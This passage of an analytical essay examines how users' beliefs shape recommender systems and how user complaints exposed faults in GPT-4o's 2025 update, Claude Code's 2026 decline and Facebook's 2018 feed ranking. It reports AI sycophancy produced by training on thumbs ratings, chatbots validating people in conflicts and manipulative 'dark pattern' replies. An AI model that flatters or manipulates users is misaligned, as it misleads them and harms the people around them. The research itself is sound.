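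A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) analysed data from 762 people drawn from a representative panel of American adults. Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. One group had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and another had an identical-looking slider that showed a random selection. Two groups had no control; one saw posts in chronological order and the other saw them shuffled. The fifth group had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

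Converted to a seven-point scale, the largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control. A second analysis, of 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds in the main experiment or two follow-up experiments, also found little difference in average satisfaction.

The average effect was small partly because only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised their estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Those who left the slider alone were no more satisfied than people without one, and the swap button had little effect. This suggests the sliders worked through people's expectations. But people chose whether to use a slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the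 researchers didn't measure.

The original slider may also have been more useful than a true placebo. Participants in the 2018 study saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider showed them new ones. In the 2025 study, participants could get more posts by scrolling instead.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, also casts doubt on the idea that a meaningless choice makes people feel in control. When options were functionally identical, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, choosing between them rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result.

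People's beliefs about a system can affect how they judge it. Hsu and colleagues describe experiments in which players felt more immersed in a game after hearing that an AI was adapting it to them, although there was no such AI. Kloft and colleagues (2023) conclude that expectations are critical to how people assess AI systems, whether or not there is a working system.

Controls that work can make a clearer difference. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found that TikTok users felt more in control and had a less distorted sense of time when they had to start each video themselves. But participants most liked a design that divided the feed into pages, which had subtler measured effects.

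Low expectations might have the opposite effect from a placebo. Hsu and colleagues suggest that users who distrust a platform's settings may get less satisfaction even from settings that work. That could be one reason people doubt TikTok's "Not interested" button, which substantially reduced unwanted videos in the sock-puppet tests.

### How theories change what a system learns

Recommendation algorithms usually treat a like as a sign that the user enjoyed something. But a user may also click, or avoid clicking, to influence future recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call such users strategic and contrast them with naive users, who respond only to what is in front of them. In simplified form, the two kinds of user choose their response b to an item z like this:

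naive: maximise U(z, b)

strategic: maximise U(z, b) + expected enjoyment of later recommendations

U(z, b) is how much the user enjoys the item when responding that way. The second part of the strategic formula depends on what the user believes the algorithm will do with the response, whether or not the belief is true.

To test whether people behave strategically, the researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's taste in music. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The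 rest got no new information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. People over 35 also changed their behaviour, although the researchers had expected younger people to be more strategic.

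Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of buttons that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause. But if people were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change how people click, but the reason is less clear.

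In a survey afterwards, one participant said they had given a thumbs-up during the experiment to a song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. Many described similar tactics on real platforms. One clicked "like" on YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, so that the algorithm wouldn't pigeonhole them. The researchers estimate that 47% of participants behaved strategically on the platforms they use. This figure is rough, because they had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

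A user's false theory about a system can make her feedback misleading. In an invented example, a listener enjoys power ballads but wants them to make up only a fifth of her recommendations. She never likes one because she thinks a single like would make the service play little else. If she had liked the ballads she enjoyed, the service would have recommended about the right number.

Suppose that people who enjoy a genre like 40% of its songs, and people who don't enjoy it like 5%. The service starts by assuming a 50% chance that she enjoys ballads. It plays her ten, and she likes none of them:

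P(enjoys ballads | no likes) = 0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.006 / 0.605 ≈ 1%

The service therefore stops playing ballads. It is accurate by its own measure, since it predicts that she won't like ballads and she never clicks "like" on one. She never tests her theory, so she has no chance to learn that it is false. If she complains that the service doesn't understand her taste, she will be right, but an engineer who compares its predictions with her clicks will find nothing wrong.

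The same problem can affect a company's experiments. As Cen and colleagues point out, a new algorithm might get more likes than the old one because users like its recommendations less and are clicking more often to correct them. The company could then wrongly conclude that users prefer the new algorithm.

A company can also change its own data by changing what users believe. Hsu and colleagues describe an experiment from around 2014 in which the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. These users were almost twice as likely to start and sustain a conversation. An algorithm trained on those conversations would have learned to rate some poor matches as good. Bucher (2016), who drew on tweets and interviews with 25 people about Facebook, similarly argues that users' ideas about an algorithm help shape it.

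### Trust that follows reliability

Trust helps people spot a system's errors only if they trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, so a rise in trust is not always an improvement. Suppose an automated system grades 100 essays, 80 of them correctly, and each student decides whether to accept the grade or challenge it.

| | Correct grades accepted | Wrong grades accepted | All grades accepted | Wrong grades challenged |
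|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 8 |
| Reassuring explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 2 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 14 |

In these invented figures, the reassuring explanation increases trust the most, so it would look best in a survey that measured only trust. But students still accept wrong grades as readily as correct ones. Because most grades are correct, the number of students who make the right decision rises from 56 to 74. However, the number of wrong grades that students challenge falls from eight to two, so course staff will hear about fewer of the system's mistakes. With the informative explanation, 86 students make the right decision and staff hear about 14 mistakes.

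Some extra trust in the grading algorithm that Kizilcec studied was probably justified, because earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But everyone in the explanation group read the same description of the procedure, which couldn't help them work out whether their own grade was wrong. Similarly, in Steyvers and colleagues' chatbot experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

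### Should companies explain their systems?

There are good reasons to explain a system to its users. P3 didn't know about Facebook's filter, so she spent years thinking that her friend wasn't close to her. The listener who avoided liking ballads could have had the music she wanted if she had known what a like did. Knowing how a system works may also help people make specific complaints, and Kizilcec cites a theory that people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the procedure fair.

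The main objection is that the companies that write the explanations have an interest in reassuring people. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) warn in *The Algorithm and the User* that research into how users understand systems can be used to manipulate users as well as support them. Hsu and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which let users limit data sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit led to a $5 billion settlement. Even an accurate description can give people too much confidence. Some Facebook users, for example, thought turning off ads based on data from partners would also stop Facebook from tracking them.

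This objection is strongest when a company judges an explanation by how much it increases trust. A better test would be to show the explanation to some people with a correct result and to others with a faulty one. If the explanation is informative, people should trust the faulty result less than the correct one. X's account files could fail this test if they reassured creators with hidden restrictions as much as they reassured everyone else.

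Kizilcec recommends that systems explain their procedures when users get an unexpected result, since that is when the explanation had the most effect. But these users are also the most likely to have found a fault. If the explanation only calms them down, the company may lose some of its most useful reports.

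## Cases where complaints exposed a fault that tests had missed

Users sometimes find faults that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 released changes that had passed internal tests but had faults that users then found. Publishers and political parties complained about a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking that had improved the metrics the company cared about, and Facebook's own data scientists came to agree with the complaints.

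These three cases are well known because the complaints turned out to be right, so they can't show how often complaints are right. To estimate that, we would also need to know how many similar waves of complaints turned out to be wrong.

### ChatGPT starts to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users immediately complained about unearned flattery, such as ChatGPT telling people they were geniuses. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

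OpenAI had to find the cause of the symptom these users described. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, several reward signals rate the model's answers, and highly rated answers become more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

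A simplified formula shows how that can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Here w is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.4, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9 (all invented numbers).

| Weight on ratings (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
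| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer until w passes about 0.29, and then it favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its offline tests covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, but none specifically measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. According to four employees, these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, so this one relied partly on the signal that had helped cause the fault.

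OpenAI's team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the new version felt off. The company says that some expert testers had a vague sense of this, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem.

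OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers was easier to defend before the release than after it. The numbers were good, and a few testers were uneasy. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd behaviour is common in new models, that it can be hard to say what is off, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

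### Why ratings and complaints disagreed

Users rated the new version favourably, but users also condemned it in their complaints. One likely reason is that people rate a single answer just after reading it. Someone who has shared a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but the praise loses its value when ChatGPT says the same about their next three ideas, or about somebody else's obviously bad one.

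A release also reaches far more users than a test. If one person in 10,000 is annoyed enough to complain publicly, an A/B test with 50,000 people produces five complaints, while a release to 100 million produces 10,000. An average rating can also be favorable when many people mildly prefer a change and a few strongly object to it. OpenAI has not published data showing how much each of these factors contributed.

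Complaints were not a reliable guide to the whole problem, though, because an early sign of trouble was praise. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

The rollback also restored a version from late March that was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the restored version was one of them. The loudest complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw the worst version, but a milder form of the fault remained in the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Other users then complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

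Counting complaints alone would therefore have supported both removing the warmth and restoring it. The April complaints were more useful because they included answers that people could judge without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. For example, anyone could see that a café serving soggy cereal is a poor investment.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery, but some could stay satisfied with it for years. OpenAI later addressed the failure more directly by promising to block a release over testers' concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

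### Claude Code gets worse three times

In early March 2026, users began reporting that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, seemed less intelligent. Over the next few weeks, they also found that it forgot what it was doing, repeated itself and used up their allowances faster. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

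| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons about a task. At high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A message in the program explained the change to a medium default, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

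The bug came from an attempt to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so it can refer to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but the program did so at every later turn too, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its plan. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why allowances ran out faster.

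The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing its instructions one line at a time, and one test showed that this instruction had reduced performance by 3%.

Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

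Tests can miss a fault that is obvious to some users. Suppose a tool succeeds 80% of the time, but a bug cuts this to 50% in sessions that have been idle for an hour. If one session in ten is like that, the overall success rate only falls to 77%. Tests that always start with a new session would miss the drop entirely. But a programmer who leaves a session open over lunch every day will see the tool fail half the time in the afternoon.

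Anthropic said the fixes were possible because users had sent in their sessions or posted specific, reproducible examples. The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. According to the technology site VentureBeat, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. She found that Claude had moved from reading the relevant files first to editing straight away.

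Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for her work but disputed her main conclusion. A February update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen, but he said it had not reduced the reasoning itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* found that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave, although the company had not confirmed all her claims.

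However, Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before the first of the three changes in March. A separate update that month, which let the model decide how much to reason about each request, might partly explain the earlier start. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, examined five transcripts from a user who had been on high effort throughout. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic's list of three causes may therefore be incomplete.

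### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

By mid-April, many users believed that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports speculation that the company wanted to cut costs or free up computing power for Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. Others suspected that the company weakened Claude at busy times. A rival theory was that users' expectations had risen while Claude stayed the same.

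The users who suspected a shortage had some evidence. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a series of outages and notes that Anthropic had announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. In late March, an Anthropic employee said that users would reach their session limits sooner during peak hours, "to manage growing demand for Claude".

Users were right that the product had become worse. Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Users who thought that Anthropic had altered the underlying model were wrong, because developers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface were not affected. Anthropic's account also does not support the theory about busy times, since none of the three changes depended on the time of day.

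The users were partly right about intent. The bug was an accident. Anthropic deliberately instructed the model to write less, but had not expected this to harm quality. It also deliberately lowered the default effort setting, knowing from its own tests that this traded some intelligence for speed. The company's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" can still be true, because a default setting is not part of the model, but the distinction made little difference to a programmer who kept the default.

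It is unclear whether Anthropic cut reasoning to save computing power, and outsiders would need to see its internal discussions to find out. Less reasoning is faster for users and cheaper for the company, so both motives would lead to the same decision. Anthropic said it wanted to reduce delays and help users' allowances last longer. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that, in the case of the deleted reasoning, the explanation about delays was "a convenient excuse". *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but insisted that the faults had specific technical causes.

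Users were right to suspect a decline, but some of the evidence that persuaded them was poor. On 12 April, BridgeMind, a company that had tested Claude Opus 4.6 for accuracy, announced that the model's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and the post spread widely. VentureBeat reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks that both tests included, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

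Two months later, and for a different reason, Anthropic did weaken a model's answers without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the new model gave less effective help with developing cutting-edge AI, a restriction the company estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Critics found the policy in a 319-page document that Anthropic had published with the model, and within about a day the company agreed to make the restriction visible.

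The June policy shows that a company can have reasons to weaken a product without telling the person using it, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's motives in March. It also does not test whether users can detect such weakening from the answers, because the document disclosed the policy on the day of release.

### Facebook rewards arguments

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people would benefit from interacting more with friends and family and spending less time passively watching videos. According to internal documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually leave.

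*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points Facebook used internally to measure the change's success. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the totals according to how closely the people involved were connected.

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching people with its posts about animals and self-care.

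The point system shows why an argument could do so well. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant and all 13,000 shares came without text, the article earned 480,000 points from comments and 65,000 from shares, for a total of 545,000 before any adjustments. An animal video that drew only likes would have needed 545,000 of them to match it.

Political parties made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had changed its posts from half negative to 80% negative and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

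The change had worked by Facebook's main measures: tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Its data scientists later concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was making angry voices louder.

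Data from outside Facebook give the complaints some support. Dominik Batorski of the analytics company Sotrender analyzed Polish parties' official pages (Stars and Stripes, 2021, republishing a Washington Post article). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, while earlier there had been more of a mix. But the algorithm can't explain every party's change in tone. Civic Platform, a major party, had already become more negative in 2015, and its rival Law and Justice posted more positive messages on its main page after 2018.

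*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) studied posts from public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. It estimated that in the first year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than it would otherwise have been (for example, about 21% instead of 18%). The number of political posts barely changed, so the difference came from a fall in other posts. This fits Peretti's complaint that harmless material no longer did well. However, the study measured what pages posted, not what the feed showed, and other events could also have affected the pages.

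*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that comments were concentrated on news from the ideological extremes, which suggests that giving comments more weight would make such news more visible.

### Did users detect the wrong goal?

Facebook's ranking change is the clearest of these cases in which people outside a company identified a misaligned optimization and not just its symptoms. The system was working as Facebook had designed it, but Peretti recognized that the target it optimized did not serve its intended purpose. He wrote that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions".

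OpenAI had also optimized GPT-4o for the wrong thing, and the link between the ratings and the flattery is better documented than the link between Facebook's points and political anger. But OpenAI, rather than the users who identified the bad behaviour, identified the target. The Claude Code bug did not involve a wrong target. The lower effort setting came closer, since Anthropic had overvalued speed, but it was a single choice that the company could reverse.

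Publishers and political parties were unusually well placed to work out what Facebook rewarded, because they published many kinds of post and could compare the results. People who only read their feeds can't make that comparison. The ordinary users in Facebook's surveys noticed that their feeds had become worse, but the company did not learn why from their answers.

The people who complained also had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm for its attacks. A comment from the social media chief of Poland's far-right Confederation party is more credible for this reason. He called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm", although the party's emotional posts did well under it and he did not want it changed much.

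Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, drew a different conclusion from the same ranking change. He said that Facebook's talk of a healthier platform was a cover for showing fewer conservative videos, and he and other Republicans complained to the company in June 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study that found a shift in favour of local Republican parties late that year. The researchers could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm, and conservative videos may have fared differently from local parties' posts. Even so, Facebook could not have found the fault by believing every complaint about the change.

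Facebook replied that its ranking had not caused the world's political divisions, many of which were growing before the company existed. That may be true, but the complaint was narrower. A feed can reward divisive posts, and so encourage parties to write more of them, without being the main reason people are divided.

Facebook was slow to act on what it had learned. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020, the company stopped boosting posts for their expected reshares and comments further down the chain, but mainly for civic and health information. It cut the weight of an angry reaction in stages from five points to zero by October 2020. It did not announce wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts until August 2021.

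OpenAI could return to an earlier version within days of the first complaints, but Anthropic needed weeks, largely because it could not reproduce what users were describing. Facebook's data scientists understood the problem by 2019, but a broad fix risked lowering the measure that the 2018 change was meant to raise. When staff proposed one in April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

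## False alarms and harms that users do not report

Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic all received complaints that turned out to reflect real problems. But when a new wave of complaints arrives, a company can't yet know whether it is a false alarm. It also can't conclude from a week with few complaints that nothing is wrong, because users miss some faults completely.

### How much a wave of complaints proves

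As an invented example, suppose a company releases 1,000 updates, and 2% of them have a serious fault. Complaints surge after 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Complaints surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound updates | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| **All updates** | **212** | **788** | **1,000** |

Of the 212 updates that set off a surge, only 16 are faulty, so the probability of a fault after a surge is about 7.5%. These users are fairly good at detecting faults, since they are four times as likely to complain in large numbers after a faulty update as after a sound one. Most surges are still false alarms because sound updates are 49 times as common. A 7.5% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to investigate, but probably not to withdraw the update straight away.

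A second surge can add a lot. Suppose users of another forum, who have not seen the first complaints, also start complaining, and the same rates apply to them:

P(fault | two surges) = (0.02 × 0.8²) / (0.02 × 0.8² + 0.98 × 0.2²) = 0.0128 / 0.052 ≈ 25%

This calculation assumes that the two surges are independent. If people on the second forum mostly repeat what they read on the first, as creators often do with theories about an algorithm, they will complain whether or not the update is faulty. Suppose they complain 95% of the time when it is faulty and 90% of the time when it is sound. The second surge then raises the probability of a fault only from 7.5% to 7.9%.

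Surges of complaints on two forums can also be linked even if neither group copied the other. If users everywhere have come to expect more from chatbots, people on both forums may be disappointed by the same update even if nothing is wrong with it.

### The same chatbots, harsher verdicts

When programmers complained about Claude Code in 2026, one rival theory was that their expectations had risen while Claude stayed the same. Complaints alone can't settle this, because people may complain either when a product gets worse or when they come to expect more of it.

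Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor writes a question, gets answers from two models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change. Some of the models were dated versions that their developers had published as fixed. The others had weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) that were public in a single final version.

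They described a voter's decision with a simple rule:

vote "both are bad" if max(quality of A, quality of B) < r

Quality here means quality as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Suppose a voter rates answer A six out of ten and answer B four. If r is 5, the voter picks A. If r has risen to 7 a year later, the same voter rejects both but still thinks A is better.

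The votes followed this pattern. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between these periods in all fourteen pairs, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Voters' preferences between the models were much steadier. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, people who chose a winner picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend. That share should have fallen if voters had become careless or the stronger model had deteriorated. Equal deterioration in both models would have left it unchanged, but that is implausible for models with fixed weights, and pairs of those models had an even steeper rise in "both are bad" votes.

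Chen and colleagues' checks suggest that two other possible explanations, harder questions and technical changes, account for at most part of the trend. When they adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, the rise was 1.63 points a month. Among easy questions in English with a single answer from each model, it was 1.30. Companies may have changed how they ran supposedly fixed models, but the rise was still 1.16 points among models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The researchers could not compare votes on identical questions because the public data did not include their text.

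Individual voters who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they arrived, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each later month. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be a household. But people were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards rose gradually.

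Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a chatbot against the progress of chatbots in general. The newcomers fit this explanation because they had probably used better AI before, but the researchers had no record of what else anyone had used.

They also could not tell whether voters had become more demanding or better at spotting mistakes. The difference matters for user reports, because someone who has learned to check a chatbot's references may complain that it has started inventing them when it always did. That user is reporting a real fault but is mistaken in thinking it is new.

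A company could easily misread such votes. Of the 18 unchanging models with the most votes, 17 seemed to get significantly worse, with "both are bad" votes rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

However, rising standards poorly explain a sudden surge. At 1.71 points a month, the share of rejected answers would grow by about 0.3 points in five days, the length of the GPT-4o episode. Even over the roughly six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, it would grow by less than three points. Other users' standards may also rise more slowly than those of Arena's voters, who enjoy comparing chatbots.

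### Backlash after a release

A new model can set off a surge of complaints even if nothing is wrong with it. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to classify each post's attitude to the chatbot it mentioned, then compared the posts before and after each release. The changes below are in percentage points.

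| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What users discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding, after Claude Code became widely available |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet promises, Grok's personality, Elon Musk |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The loss of GPT-4o, broken routines for writing and coding |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime, censorship |

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had the worst reaction of any release, even though many users admired its abilities and price. The number of posts about DeepSeek in the comparison rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many of the new users could not get the service to work. Their reports of outages were correct, but the surge in posts did not measure the quality of the model's answers.

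When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without giving users a choice, users wrote about losing a companion and about work that no longer came out as they wanted. A new model can be better on average and still disrupt a routine that someone built around the old one. The complaint would be accurate, but the remedy might be to keep the old model available rather than change the new one.

GPT-4o disappointed people when it launched in 2024 because OpenAI had demonstrated live voice conversation and other features that most users could not yet try. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in any topic. These users were comparing the product with a demonstration, so their complaints are weak evidence about whether it had become worse.

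The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, as we would expect if users' standards were rising. But the share about Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Rising standards evidently don't always lead to more complaints, perhaps because a product can improve faster than its users' expectations.

The researchers measured opinions but did not test the models, so they can't say what proportion of the surges were false alarms. Reddit users are also more technical than most, and the people who post after a release may not be the ones who posted before it, as DeepSeek's nineteenfold increase shows.

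### When users like the harmful answer

A company can reduce false alarms by investigating each surge in reports before it acts. Unreported harms are harder to address because they produce no surge to investigate. Users sometimes don't report a harm because they like what the system is doing to them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots' advice about personal conflicts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post had said that the writer was in the wrong. They gave the same posts to eleven AI models, which on average answered that the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

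The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined having written one of four of these posts and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the human commenters. In another, 800 participants each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

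After the live conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some praised it as "objective" or "fair", and people whose chatbot had criticised them made such comments about as often.

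The comparison in this experiment was rather lopsided because one chatbot had to call the user's behaviour unacceptable instead of staying neutral. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes, so some participants may have had good reason to dislike that chatbot. This objection applies less to the experiment with imagined conflicts because the critical answers followed the human commenters' arguments. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher.

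In the 2026 version in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that across three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction was enough to make people less willing to take responsibility. Someone who has just had such an interaction has no reason to report it, because they feel better and think the advice was honest. The friend who never gets an apology is worse off, but hasn't seen the conversation and so doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

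Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives companies little reason to reduce sycophancy, and that training on users' ratings could increase it. The GPT-4o update showed that this pressure exists, but models have not become more sycophantic with each generation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial rise over time in either agreement or flattery.

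*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions of ChatGPT it analysed. Some users worried, for example, that constant validation might encourage people to cut off friends and family. Others in the same discussions liked ChatGPT's behaviour, and some defended it with ideas from psychotherapy. A company could learn from counting these opinions that its users disagreed, but not which of them were getting bad advice.

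### Manipulation that looks like good manners

Users may also fail to recognise behaviour they would otherwise reject. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven short conversations. Each had two possible chatbot responses, one neutral and one with a "dark pattern", the researchers' term for a manipulative or deceptive way of steering users. Participants did not know this when the interviewer asked whether anything in either response seemed manipulative.

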